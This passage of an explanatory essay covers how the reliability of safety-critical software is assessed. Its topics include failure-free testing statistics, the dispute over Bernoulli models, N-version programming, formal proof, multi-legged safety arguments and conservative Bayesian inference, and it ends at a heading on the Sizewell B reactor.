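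Even a small suspicion that failures cluster can greatly weaken what failure-free testing demonstrates. Salako and Zhao considered a system that had passed 100,000 tests and an assessor who did not believe it could be free of faults. If the assessor was certain that the tests were independent, they could be 99% confident that the pfd was below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If they had begun with a 0.35% suspicion that failures clustered, the 99% confidence limit rose to 0.1, about two thousand times higher.

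This is deliberately a worst case. Salako and Zhao ask the assessor for a few beliefs, such as a 75% chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and then look for the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with them. In their analysis, a system that meets its goal only just meets it, so even that system would be expected to fail eventually. After enough tests without a failure, the most likely explanation is that the tests were too easy or the oracle was broken, and confidence in the claim starts to fall.

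Confidence does not fall if the system might have no faults, but the suspicion of clustering still limits how high it can go. An assessor who begins with a 70% belief that the system is fault-free and a 1% suspicion of clustering can be sure of reaching only about 98.6% confidence, however long the tests continue. To go further, the assessor needs another reason to trust the tests. A few early failures can provide one, since they prove that the tests can detect failures.

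### The dispute over software reliability statistics

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In a mailing-list message titled *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor (2015) told Littlewood that he had been wrong for over 30 years, because software either works in its context of use or it doesn't. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, objected more specifically that the formula treats runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials like coin tosses, with the same chance of success every time. Most programs have memory, however, so their chance of success can change from one run to the next.

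Daniels and Tudor imagined a program with a counter that cannot exceed 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. They argued that in both cases, just before the failure, the clean record would have given people high confidence that the program was correct.

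Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that both examples break the conditions of the model. A proper trial starts from a known state, so engineers must reset the counter before each trial. The date is an input to the second program, and a test that ended in 2020 gives no evidence of how the program handles later dates. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the failure to sample all the relevant dates a textbook mistake. They defended the coin-toss model for reactor protection, where demands may come a year apart and one demand is unlikely to affect the next. For programs with memory, they pointed to methods they had published in 1997.

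The formula also supports a weaker claim than Daniels and Tudor suggest. After 35,040 failure-free hours, it gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A program that fails once every leap year has a rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the claim would have been true. The counter program would also have met its limit. A failure-free record never gives high confidence that a program is correct, or that it will run for as long again without failing.

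The examples do show a danger that an average rate hides, because every copy of the leap-year program would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor added that a million copies running for an hour each add up to a million hours but give no assurance that any copy will run for two. Ladkin disagreed and saw many short runs as practically the same as one long run. That view is reasonable if the software returns to a fixed state before each trial. If it builds up memory as it runs, Daniels and Tudor are right, and testers can't safely replace one long run with many short ones.

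Both sides accept that no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ladkin also agreed that engineers cannot simply look up the required hours in IEC 61508's table. The two sides disagree about what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor relied on the good safety record of the aircraft software guidelines, which by then covered nearly 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is a statistical argument without numbers. To apply it to the next aircraft, someone would have to show that past systems had consistently met 10⁻⁹ and that they had done so because they followed the guidelines.

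They were more worried that the attack would discourage testing on systems with modest targets, where testing does work. Ladkin gave the example of a company whose industrial sensors had run for decades without a software failure. The company had written the software before IEC 61508 existed, and the standard nominally required it to rewrite the code for any new safety-critical use. That would replace software that had a long record with software that had almost none. To rely on the old record instead, the company would have to show that the new application gives the sensors the same mix of inputs, and that somebody had noticed and reported every earlier failure.

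## Can other kinds of evidence replace testing?

Testing can demonstrate only modest dependability before a system enters service, so engineers have looked for evidence that is quicker to collect. They can point to a careful development process, write several versions of the same program, or prove mathematically that the code is correct. Littlewood considered all three in 2000 and thought they were, if anything, weaker evidence of reliability than watching how often the program fails.

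### Following a good process

The aviation guidelines DO-178 set objectives for developers, such as documenting the requirements and tracing each test to one of them. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more objectives the developers must meet. IEC 61508 similarly recommends techniques for each safety integrity level. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observed in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers and assessors then accept that the software has reached its level because the team followed the process. They don't necessarily collect quantitative evidence that it has. Checking this later is also hard, because investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents and failure data are commercially sensitive.

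Gérard Ladier of Airbus defended this approach in 2003, arguing that nobody can work out from a finished program how many errors remain in it, so assurance has to come from the way people developed it. "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe," he said. That is a good reason to require a good development process, but a good process can still produce software with errors. Littlewood accepted that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but saw no evidence that it is sufficient.

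He gave two reasons why following a process does not produce a reliability figure. Surprisingly little data existed on how reliable the products of any particular process had been, and even plentiful data would only show what to expect on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the systems from one process have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and 5% have a pfd of 10⁻². The average is about 0.0006, which is below 10⁻³, yet one system in twenty misses that target by a factor of ten. Such a record would justify 95% confidence that the next system meets 10⁻³, provided that the process and the type of system stayed the same.

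Manufacturers often make the same product repeatedly, so inspectors can judge the process by sampling goods from the production line, then rely on the process for the goods they didn't sample. The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that software teams rarely make the same product twice, so evidence about one system is of little use in judging another. It adds that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

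The best evidence for the standards is the safety record of the aircraft built under them. In 2007 Littlewood looked at Boeing's accident statistics and found that the latest, highly computerised airliners seemed safer than earlier generations, and that the types with large fleets seemed very safe. This makes it hard to believe that the standards are useless, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the aircraft's safety.

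In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) considered several explanations for the record. The rules draw on long experience and people apply them diligently, but the industry's caution and safety culture may also have helped, and outsourcing could weaken both. Rushby had already argued in *Scientific Certification* that such standards work well in fields that change slowly. The record is therefore fairly good evidence for an aircraft that resembles its predecessors and comes from the same people, but much weaker evidence for the first product of a company new to aviation, even if that company meets every objective.

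### Writing the program more than once

Engineers have long protected against hardware failures by installing spare components. If two programs each had a pfd of 10⁻³ and failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. Demonstrating 10⁻³ with 99% confidence would take 4,600 test demands for each program, whereas demonstrating 10⁻⁶ directly for the pair would take 4.6 million.

N-version programming dates from 1978. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. With three programs, it can use the majority output. A Swedish railway system used two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed.

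In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

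Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. But this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The assumption of independence was badly wrong for one pair of programs. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that made the Virginia program fail, so it would have been useless as a backup. This was an extreme case, and many other pairs had no failures in common.

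Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles themselves, which is not true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

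Programs can also fail together when their authors make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood explained that when one program fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two teams working separately will both get that input wrong with probability θ². Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use, the chance that both programs fail is:

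average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 99% of demands are so easy that no program fails on them, and that on the other 1% each program has a one in ten chance of failing. The expected pfd of a single program is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. The chance that two programs both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. Adding the second program reduces the expected pfd by a factor of ten, whereas it would have reduced it by a factor of a thousand if the programs failed independently.

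Knight and Leveson studied only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Its supporters criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Littlewood noted that experiments consistently show some improvement from adding a second version. It is hard to know how much improvement to claim for a particular pair of versions.

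To measure how often the two programs fail together, engineers have to test them as a single system, which takes as many demands as they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak. The British study group's 1998 report suggested a rule of thumb of claiming little more than a tenfold improvement.

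Some engineers have also proposed comparing two versions' test results, so that nobody has to work out the right answers. This misses any fault that makes both programs give the same wrong answer. Cost was another objection, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Large language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of N-version experiments. Developers still need evidence that the versions fail on different inputs.

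### Proving that the program is correct

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input. No feasible amount of testing could show this for a complicated program, because each test checks only one input. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the aviation guidelines have had a supplement on formal methods since 2011.

A proof can still mislead because the person or tool that produces it may make an error. Littlewood pointed out that assessors can't easily allow for this, because if the proof is wrong they know nothing about the program's failure rate. The specification may also be wrong. When an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. A correct proof that the software met those requirements would not have prevented the accident.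 In 2000 Littlewood also saw strict limits on the size of program that engineers could verify, though proof takes less effort now.

Proof is most useful for very simple systems, where an assessor can reasonably believe there are no faults. Littlewood considered a protection system with a complicated primary and a much simpler backup. The primary is too complicated for anyone to believe it is perfect, so engineers estimate its pfd. For the backup, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail.

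A perfect backup would always save the system, so the system can fail only if the backup is imperfect. Littlewood then made the cautious assumption that an imperfect backup fails on every demand that defeats the primary. If the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a demand is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Multiplying the figures assumes that a failure of the primary and an imperfection in the backup are independent, which is more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently. A difficult demand can make both programs more likely to fail, but it can't make the backup imperfect, because that depends on how people built it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) extended the argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showing that if an assessor knew the true value of each probability, the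 product would be an upper limit on the system's pfd.

However, the assessor has only beliefs about those values, and *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, points out that those beliefs will not be independent. Suppose the assessor's whole 1% doubt about the backup comes from the possibility that someone misunderstood what the reactor needs. The same misunderstanding would raise the primary's pfd to 0.005. Without it, the backup is perfect and the primary's pfd is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The primary's average pfd is still 10⁻⁴ and the backup still has a 1% chance of being imperfect, but the system's chance of failure could now be as high as 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the earlier figure.

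Littlewood and Rushby dealt with this by setting aside a separate probability, C, that a common cause makes both parts fail. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on their method, takes C to be 10⁻⁵, based on a limit that the British nuclear industry places on such claims. With this allowance, the one in a million in Littlewood's example becomes:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

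About 90% of this comes from C, so improving either part would hardly change the total. The 1% chance that the backup is imperfect is also a judgement, and to make it an assessor has to consider whether the proof tool is sound and the formal specification is complete. The method replaces an impossible number of tests with a few smaller judgements, which are easier to examine but still open to dispute.

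### Adding a second line of argument

A safety case often has separate legs for testing and proof, as a British defence standard once suggested, in the hope that one will make up for weaknesses in the other. If each leg leaves an assessor with 10% doubt, the assessor can multiply the doubts and claim 99% confidence only if the legs are independent. A mistake in the specification could undermine both, because engineers prove the program against the specification and may also use it to decide whether each test result is correct.

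In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model of this problem in which an assessor wants to know whether a system's pfd is below 10⁻³. The assessor is unsure whether the specification and the test oracle are correct, and believes that if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that the program passes every test if the oracle is wrong, and that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. They then calculated how the assessor's confidence should change when the program passes all its tests, the proof succeeds, or both.

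This is the model behind Littlewood's example of an assessor who grew suspicious of the oracle. The assessor's confidence in the claim fell from 0.99583 to 0.66803 after 17,921 tests without a failure. Before the tests, the assessor thought the pfd was probably about 0.0004, well within the limit. A working oracle should therefore have reported about seven failures, and the chance that it would report none was only about 0.7%. The assessor had also given a 0.6% chance to the oracle being defective. After the tests, a working oracle and a defective one were almost equally likely explanations for the lack of failures, and the probability that the oracle was defective rose to 47%.

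The model also shows that a second leg can help or harm. In the two examples below, the assessors start with about the same confidence but have different beliefs about the system, the specification and the oracle.

| Evidence | Confidence when the second leg helps | Confidence when the second leg does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Successful proof only | 88% | 96.6% |
| Tests without a failure only | 88% | 99.96% |
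| Both | 95.5% | 96.7% |

In the first example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. If the doubts had been independent, the two legs together would have left only 1.4% (12% × 12%).

In the second example, a successful proof increases confidence on its own but reduces it when the assessor already has the test results. This assessor thought that even with a correct specification, the program had less than a 1% chance of passing the proof, because few programs are free of faults. When the program passed, the assessor's doubt about the specification rose from 0.03% to nearly 4%. The tests could do little to remove this doubt, because a wrong specification probably meant a bad oracle as well.

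Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for sets of beliefs that would produce them, and some of the beliefs look unrealistic. In the second example, for instance, the assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof reduced confidence, but in one case the tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

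The examples are still a good reason not to add up legs by intuition. An assessor can consider in advance what result they expect from each leg, and what they would conclude if the result were better. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a simpler method, which calculates confidence from how a safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones.

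### Which evidence should count most?

The 1998 British report ranked types of evidence in three ways, while warning that there are always exceptions. It usually preferred:

- deterministic evidence to statistical evidence, so a proof that a certain failure cannot happen may count for more than an estimate that it is rare;
- quantitative evidence to qualitative evidence, so the number of faults found in testing may count for more than praise for the development process;
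- direct evidence to indirect evidence, so a reliability figure from realistic tests may count for more than a record of how much of the code the tests covered.

These preferences can conflict. A proof is deterministic, but it is only indirect evidence for a pfd if nobody is sure the specification is right. A statistical test measures the pfd directly but leaves some doubt about the result. The study group did not say which preference should take priority, but it recommended that the safety case for a reactor protection system include a measurement of the software's reliability. Proof and good process would therefore add to testing rather than replace it.

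The National Research Council recommended that developers state exactly which properties a system has, how dependable each one is and what they assume about its surroundings. They would support those claims with evidence about the system itself, usually from both testing and analysis. Developers could choose their own methods but would need the expertise to choose well. Independent reviewers would need to be able to check the case for at most about a tenth of what the case cost to build.

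Process would still matter under this approach. For example, someone has to show that the software in use is the software the engineers tested. Weaver and colleagues called this backing evidence, because it shows that the direct evidence is sound. A record of who changed the code and when can be good backing evidence, even though it doesn't indicate how often the program will fail.

The council acknowledged that developers may not always be able to meet its high standards at a reasonable cost. It said that they should then simplify the system or expect less of it, and that if no acceptable compromise exists, it may not be possible to build the system with current technology.

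## How confident in the claim does an assessor need to be?

Tests, proofs and a good development process all leave an assessor with some doubt about a claim. Once a regulator accepts a claim such as "the pfd is below 10⁻³", though, engineers usually treat it as true and put 10⁻³ into the safety calculations for the whole plant. The chance that the claim is false is part of the plant's risk, because the real pfd would then be higher, perhaps much higher.

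### From doubt to risk

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a protection system's pfd is below 10⁻³ and won't say anything more precise. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average of its possible pfds, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each one is. In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how high that average could be.

Let y be the claimed limit and x the assessor's doubt. In the worst case, a true claim is only just true, so the pfd is practically y, and a false claim means that the system fails on every demand, so the pfd is 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

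(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 1% doubt and a claimed limit of 10⁻³, this is about 0.011, eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

In real safety cases, Bloomfield and colleagues had seen engineers deal with doubt by arguing for more than they needed. To be entitled to 10⁻³, the engineers would argue with high confidence for 10⁻⁴, then treat the weaker figure as certain. The formula gives the confidence this requires:

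x + 10⁻⁴ − (x × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻³, so x ≈ 0.0009

The assessor therefore needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Arguing for an even lower pfd hardly helps, because an assessor who thinks the system has no faults still needs 99.9% confidence in that. The doubt always has to be smaller than the failure probability the assessor wants to use, so a requirement of 10⁻⁵ would take more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence, and thought nobody would believe them if they did.

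The result is so severe because it assumes that if the claim is false, the system never works. Few people would believe that of a system that has passed any tests. If the assessor could be sure that the 10⁻⁴ claim was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, the worst possible pfd would be 10⁻² and about 91% confidence would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that assessors could use limits like this but warned that they are harder to defend. The confidence an assessor needs depends on how bad the system could be if the claim is false, which the assessor may know very little about.

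### Discounting a safety integrity level

Doubt also raises the average pfd under milder assumptions. A pfd can't be less than zero, but it can easily be ten times higher than an assessor's best guess. Bloomfield and colleagues represented this with a log-normal distribution, which is often used in reactor safety studies and has a long tail of high values. They kept the most likely pfd at 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2, and varied the curve's spread. The last row of the table comes from applying their formula to a wider spread.

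| Confidence that the system is in SIL 2 or better | Average pfd | Where the average falls |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| 67% | 0.01 | Boundary of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 42% | 0.026 | SIL 1 |

An assessor can therefore be right that SIL 2 is the most likely band for a system even though its average pfd is in SIL 1. This happens in the model when confidence falls below about 67%.

To see whether real judgements are lopsided in this way, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts from several European countries to assess a safety function from a published nuclear case study. They judged it after a 20-minute presentation, then again after asking for more information, after hearing what the others had been told, and after a discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, yet their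 average pfd was 0.01, at the upper limit of that band.

Twelve people and one system are too few to show how assessors judge in general. Bloomfield and colleagues also did not report a true pfd to compare the answers with, so the three doubters may have been right. But the study makes it plausible that a group can be fairly sure of a SIL and still hold beliefs that imply a worse one.

Some assessors already allow for this informally by accepting a system only as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues thought their calculations supported this practice. They suggested reducing the claim by at least two levels when a case relies mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard. They had no data to support the figure of two, so it is better read as a warning about such cases than as a measured correction.

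IEC 61508 gives little guidance on how much confidence is needed. In the edition that Bloomfield and colleagues examined, the part on software did not mention confidence. The part on hardware specified 70% confidence in failure data, barely above the point at which the average in their model falls into SIL 1. Figures of 95% and higher appeared only in examples and tables. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) adds that the standard requires more evidence at higher SILs without indicating how much confidence that evidence should provide.

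### The risk from a newly approved system

In a talk to other dependability researchers in June, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applied the same reasoning to airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but that 10% turn out to be much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who has no idea which kind of aircraft this is faces a risk of up to:

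0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is ten thousand times the certified figure. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate of how many airliners are unsafe. But approved claims do sometimes prove badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, gave the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. They also considered more favourable assumptions, with 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and certainty that the true figure is no worse than 10⁻³. The risk on an early flight could still be 10⁻⁵.

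Supporting a stronger claim with the same confidence barely reduces the early risk. If the manufacturer in Strigini's example had argued for 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁷, that risk would still be about 10⁻³, because it comes from the 10% of cases in which the argument is wrong.

Safe operation reduces the risk that people should assume, as 500 clean tests did for the protection system in the earlier example. After 500 safe flights, the risk on the next one is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. Strigini wants the operation to be free of surprises as well as accidents. A near miss can show that the safety argument was wrong before anyone is hurt, provided someone is monitoring the aircraft closely enough to notice.

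However, someone has to take those early flights, and with the same numbers, the chance of an accident in the first 100 is about 6%.

A backup claim can lower this early risk. It is a more modest claim that the engineers expect to hold even if their main claim is false. Suppose they can show that, even if the 10⁻⁷ claim is wrong, the accident probability is no worse than 10⁻⁴. The early risk is then:

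0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is a hundred times lower than without the backup. The engineers don't have to be certain of the backup either. If they are 99% confident in it and the worst case is still 10⁻², the early risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Strigini used this to explain why regulators like safety cases to include extra arguments that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

The backup claim must rest on different assumptions from the main claim. If both depend on the same list of hazards, one missing hazard could invalidate both. A backup claim also eventually stops helping, because a long enough record of safe operation makes high accident rates unlikely even without it. For a backup claim of 10⁻⁴, this takes roughly 10,000 flights.

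### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation for 500 flights assumed that a bad aircraft has an accident probability of exactly 10⁻², but an assessor will rarely know the exact figure. If they know only that it is no worse than 10⁻², they also have to consider an aircraft that crashes on average once in 500 flights, which is still very dangerous but could easily have survived so far. Allowing for such aircraft raises the risk on the next flight to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the earlier answer.

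Bishop and colleagues had published a general method for this problem in 2011, and researchers now call it conservative Bayesian inference. It works as follows:

1. The assessor states a belief that they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005.
2. An analyst considers every possible prior that agrees with this belief.
3. The analyst updates each prior with the test results, using Bayes' theorem.
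4. The analyst reports the highest chance of failure on the next demand that any of these priors gives.

The analyst does not really have to try every prior, because Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst one has a simple form. In it, the pfd is either y, the claimed limit, or some higher value z. The assessor's confidence, 1 − x, goes to y and the doubt, x, goes to z. After n demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is:

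[(1 − x) y (1 − y)ⁿ + x z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x (1 − z)ⁿ]

The analyst chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. A very high z adds little to the risk, because the system would almost certainly have failed already. If z is close to y, the system is hardly worse than claimed. The worst value lies in between, and is about 0.02 for 50 demands and the belief in step 1.

The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results for a claimed limit of 0.0005.

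| Demands without a failure | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 95% | Initial confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The figures fall fast mainly because of the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who started from the uniform prior would need about 9,200 failure-free demands to become 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005. In the right-hand column, the assessor has that confidence before testing, and the 50 demands only make it unlikely that the system is terrible if that belief is wrong. The results also assume that the tests are realistic and independent and that the oracle never misses a failure.

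However long testing continues, the figure cannot fall below 0.0005, because the worst prior assigns no probability to the system being better than the claim. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to state another belief. This could be a probability that the pfd is below some much smaller number, but Bishop and colleagues noted that experts are very poor at judging such extremes. They thought experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults, based on its simple design and formal verification. If the 99% confidence includes a 90% belief that the system is fault-free, the figure after 500 demands is 0.000042, less than a tenth of the claim.

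*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this kind of belief to explain how regulators can approve airliners that nobody could test for long enough. If assessors start out 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect another 10n hours without a critical failure. Here too, nearly all the assurance comes from the initial belief. Software without critical faults never fails critically, so 95% confidence guarantees at least a 95% chance of no critical failure over any period, even before any testing. After n hours without failure, the worst-case chance of no critical failure in the next 10n hours rises only to about 96%.

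*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argued that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so of operation, when few aircraft are flying. Flight tests before certification might number a thousand, whereas the A320 family, the paper's example, had made over 62 million flights by 2014. If the first six months go well, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that formalises this process, called confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars.

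The original method used one stated belief, and its published results covered tests without failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended it to any number of beliefs and to systems that have failed. They also assessed the chance of handling a given number of future demands, rather than the chance of failure on the next one. The worst prior usually differs between the two, so an analyst can't multiply up a cautious figure for the next demand to cover a system's lifetime.

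In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46. They also considered an assessor who agrees with the uniform prior only about the probabilities of three ranges of pfd, and says nothing about how the probability is distributed within each range. This assessor needs 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

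Their results also complicate the rule of restarting the count after a repair. If a system fails on its tenth demand and the engineers restart, they need 4,612 demands in all under the uniform prior. The more cautious approach of keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair made no difference takes 9,229 demands, or 52,320 for the assessor with only three ranges.

If the assessor specifies too little of the prior, a single failure can make it impossible to demonstrate anything. If there are only two ranges of pfd, the worst prior is that every system in the lower range is perfect and every system in the upper range is almost certain to fail. A failure rules out the perfect systems, so only those almost certain to fail remain, however many successes follow. To avoid this, the assessor needs a good reason to believe that the system is very reliable but imperfect.

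Researchers have also used the method to apply evidence from one environment to another. In one example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in a vehicle's new environment gave 84.4% confidence in its safety claim. Adding 1,000 from the old environment raised this only to 89.9%, even though the new environment was expected to contain fewer dangerous scenarios. More evidence from the old environment would have added little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limited how far it could raise confidence.

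### Looking for doubts before measuring them

Bloomfield and Rushby think an assessor should examine the argument itself before putting numbers on it. The framework they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a case to be "indefeasible", which means that people have searched for objections so thoroughly, and answered them so well, that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

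A defeater is a specific reason why the case might be wrong. Suppose the developers trust their test oracle because it worked well on the previous version of the system. A reviewer could point out that the requirements have changed since then. The oracle would have the same good record whether or not it was right about the new requirements, so the record is no evidence that it is. The developers then have to find better evidence or change the system.

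Once they have dealt with the defeaters, assessors check the logic. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are true. A case built on a list of hazards must therefore show that the list is complete. Developers can leave small doubts unresolved if they record each one and show that these doubts don't matter. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

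Assessors calculate a probability that the argument is right only after it has passed these checks. Bloomfield and Rushby defended this order in 2025 against a critique by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. Graydon and Holloway had examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one example, they reduced the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors would have rejected the case before calculating anything, because nobody could accept the list as complete.

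Even when an argument is sound, the assessor still has to choose how to calculate confidence in it. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% support a larger one. If the larger claim needs all three to be true, and the assessor makes the most cautious assumption about how the doubts combine, confidence in it is 55%. If the claims are independent and each removes doubts in a different way, it is 99.7%. By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended two of their earlier formulas for general use, because they always gave very low confidence in the main claim.

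It is also unclear when the search for defeaters is complete. The evidence that no serious doubt remains is that capable people looked hard and found none, but they could also have found none in a case that later proved wrong. If one carefully argued claim in ten were false, as in Strigini's example, the early risk to passengers would be the same however convincing the arguments were. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some uncertainty always remains. To estimate its effect, they suggest a weighted average of the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini do. The two approaches are therefore compatible, and their proponents disagree mostly about where to begin.

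Practitioners seem to prefer to start with the argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They generally preferred qualitative methods and worried about whether they could trust numerical ones. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, so these views may not be typical.

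### Can experts state such probabilities?

The strongest reason to distrust the numerical methods is that their results depend on differences in belief that people may be unable to judge. For a claim of 10⁻⁴, the 2007 formula gives a failure probability of about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.001 at 99.91%. It is hard to see how an assessor could tell whether they are 99% or 99.91% confident. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged that it is difficult to get even one or two reliable probabilities from an expert. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of beliefs an expert has to state, but the result then depends heavily on those few.

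An assessor who decides, without using numbers, that no credible doubt remains is still judging confidence. Other people can't easily see how confident the assessor is or compare that confidence with the risk.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed basing these judgements partly on history. Researchers could study how often approved safety claims for each kind of system turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Aviation regulators, for example, publish directives requiring repairs when they discover a dangerous flaw in an aircraft in service. With a record like this, an assessor who claimed 99.9% confidence would have to explain why the new aircraft's safety case was so much better than the earlier ones, although the record wouldn't show whether that particular aircraft was safe.

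Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also considered why regulators and companies still treat approved claims as true. Doing so is simpler, and nobody wants to defend what sounds like gambling with people's lives. Many people who accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents are still uneasy about being unsure of that probability. Bishop and his colleagues wondered whether the pretence might also benefit society, for example by preventing some kinds of corruption in the approval process, though they were sure it encourages other kinds.

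## How was the question settled for the Sizewell B reactor?

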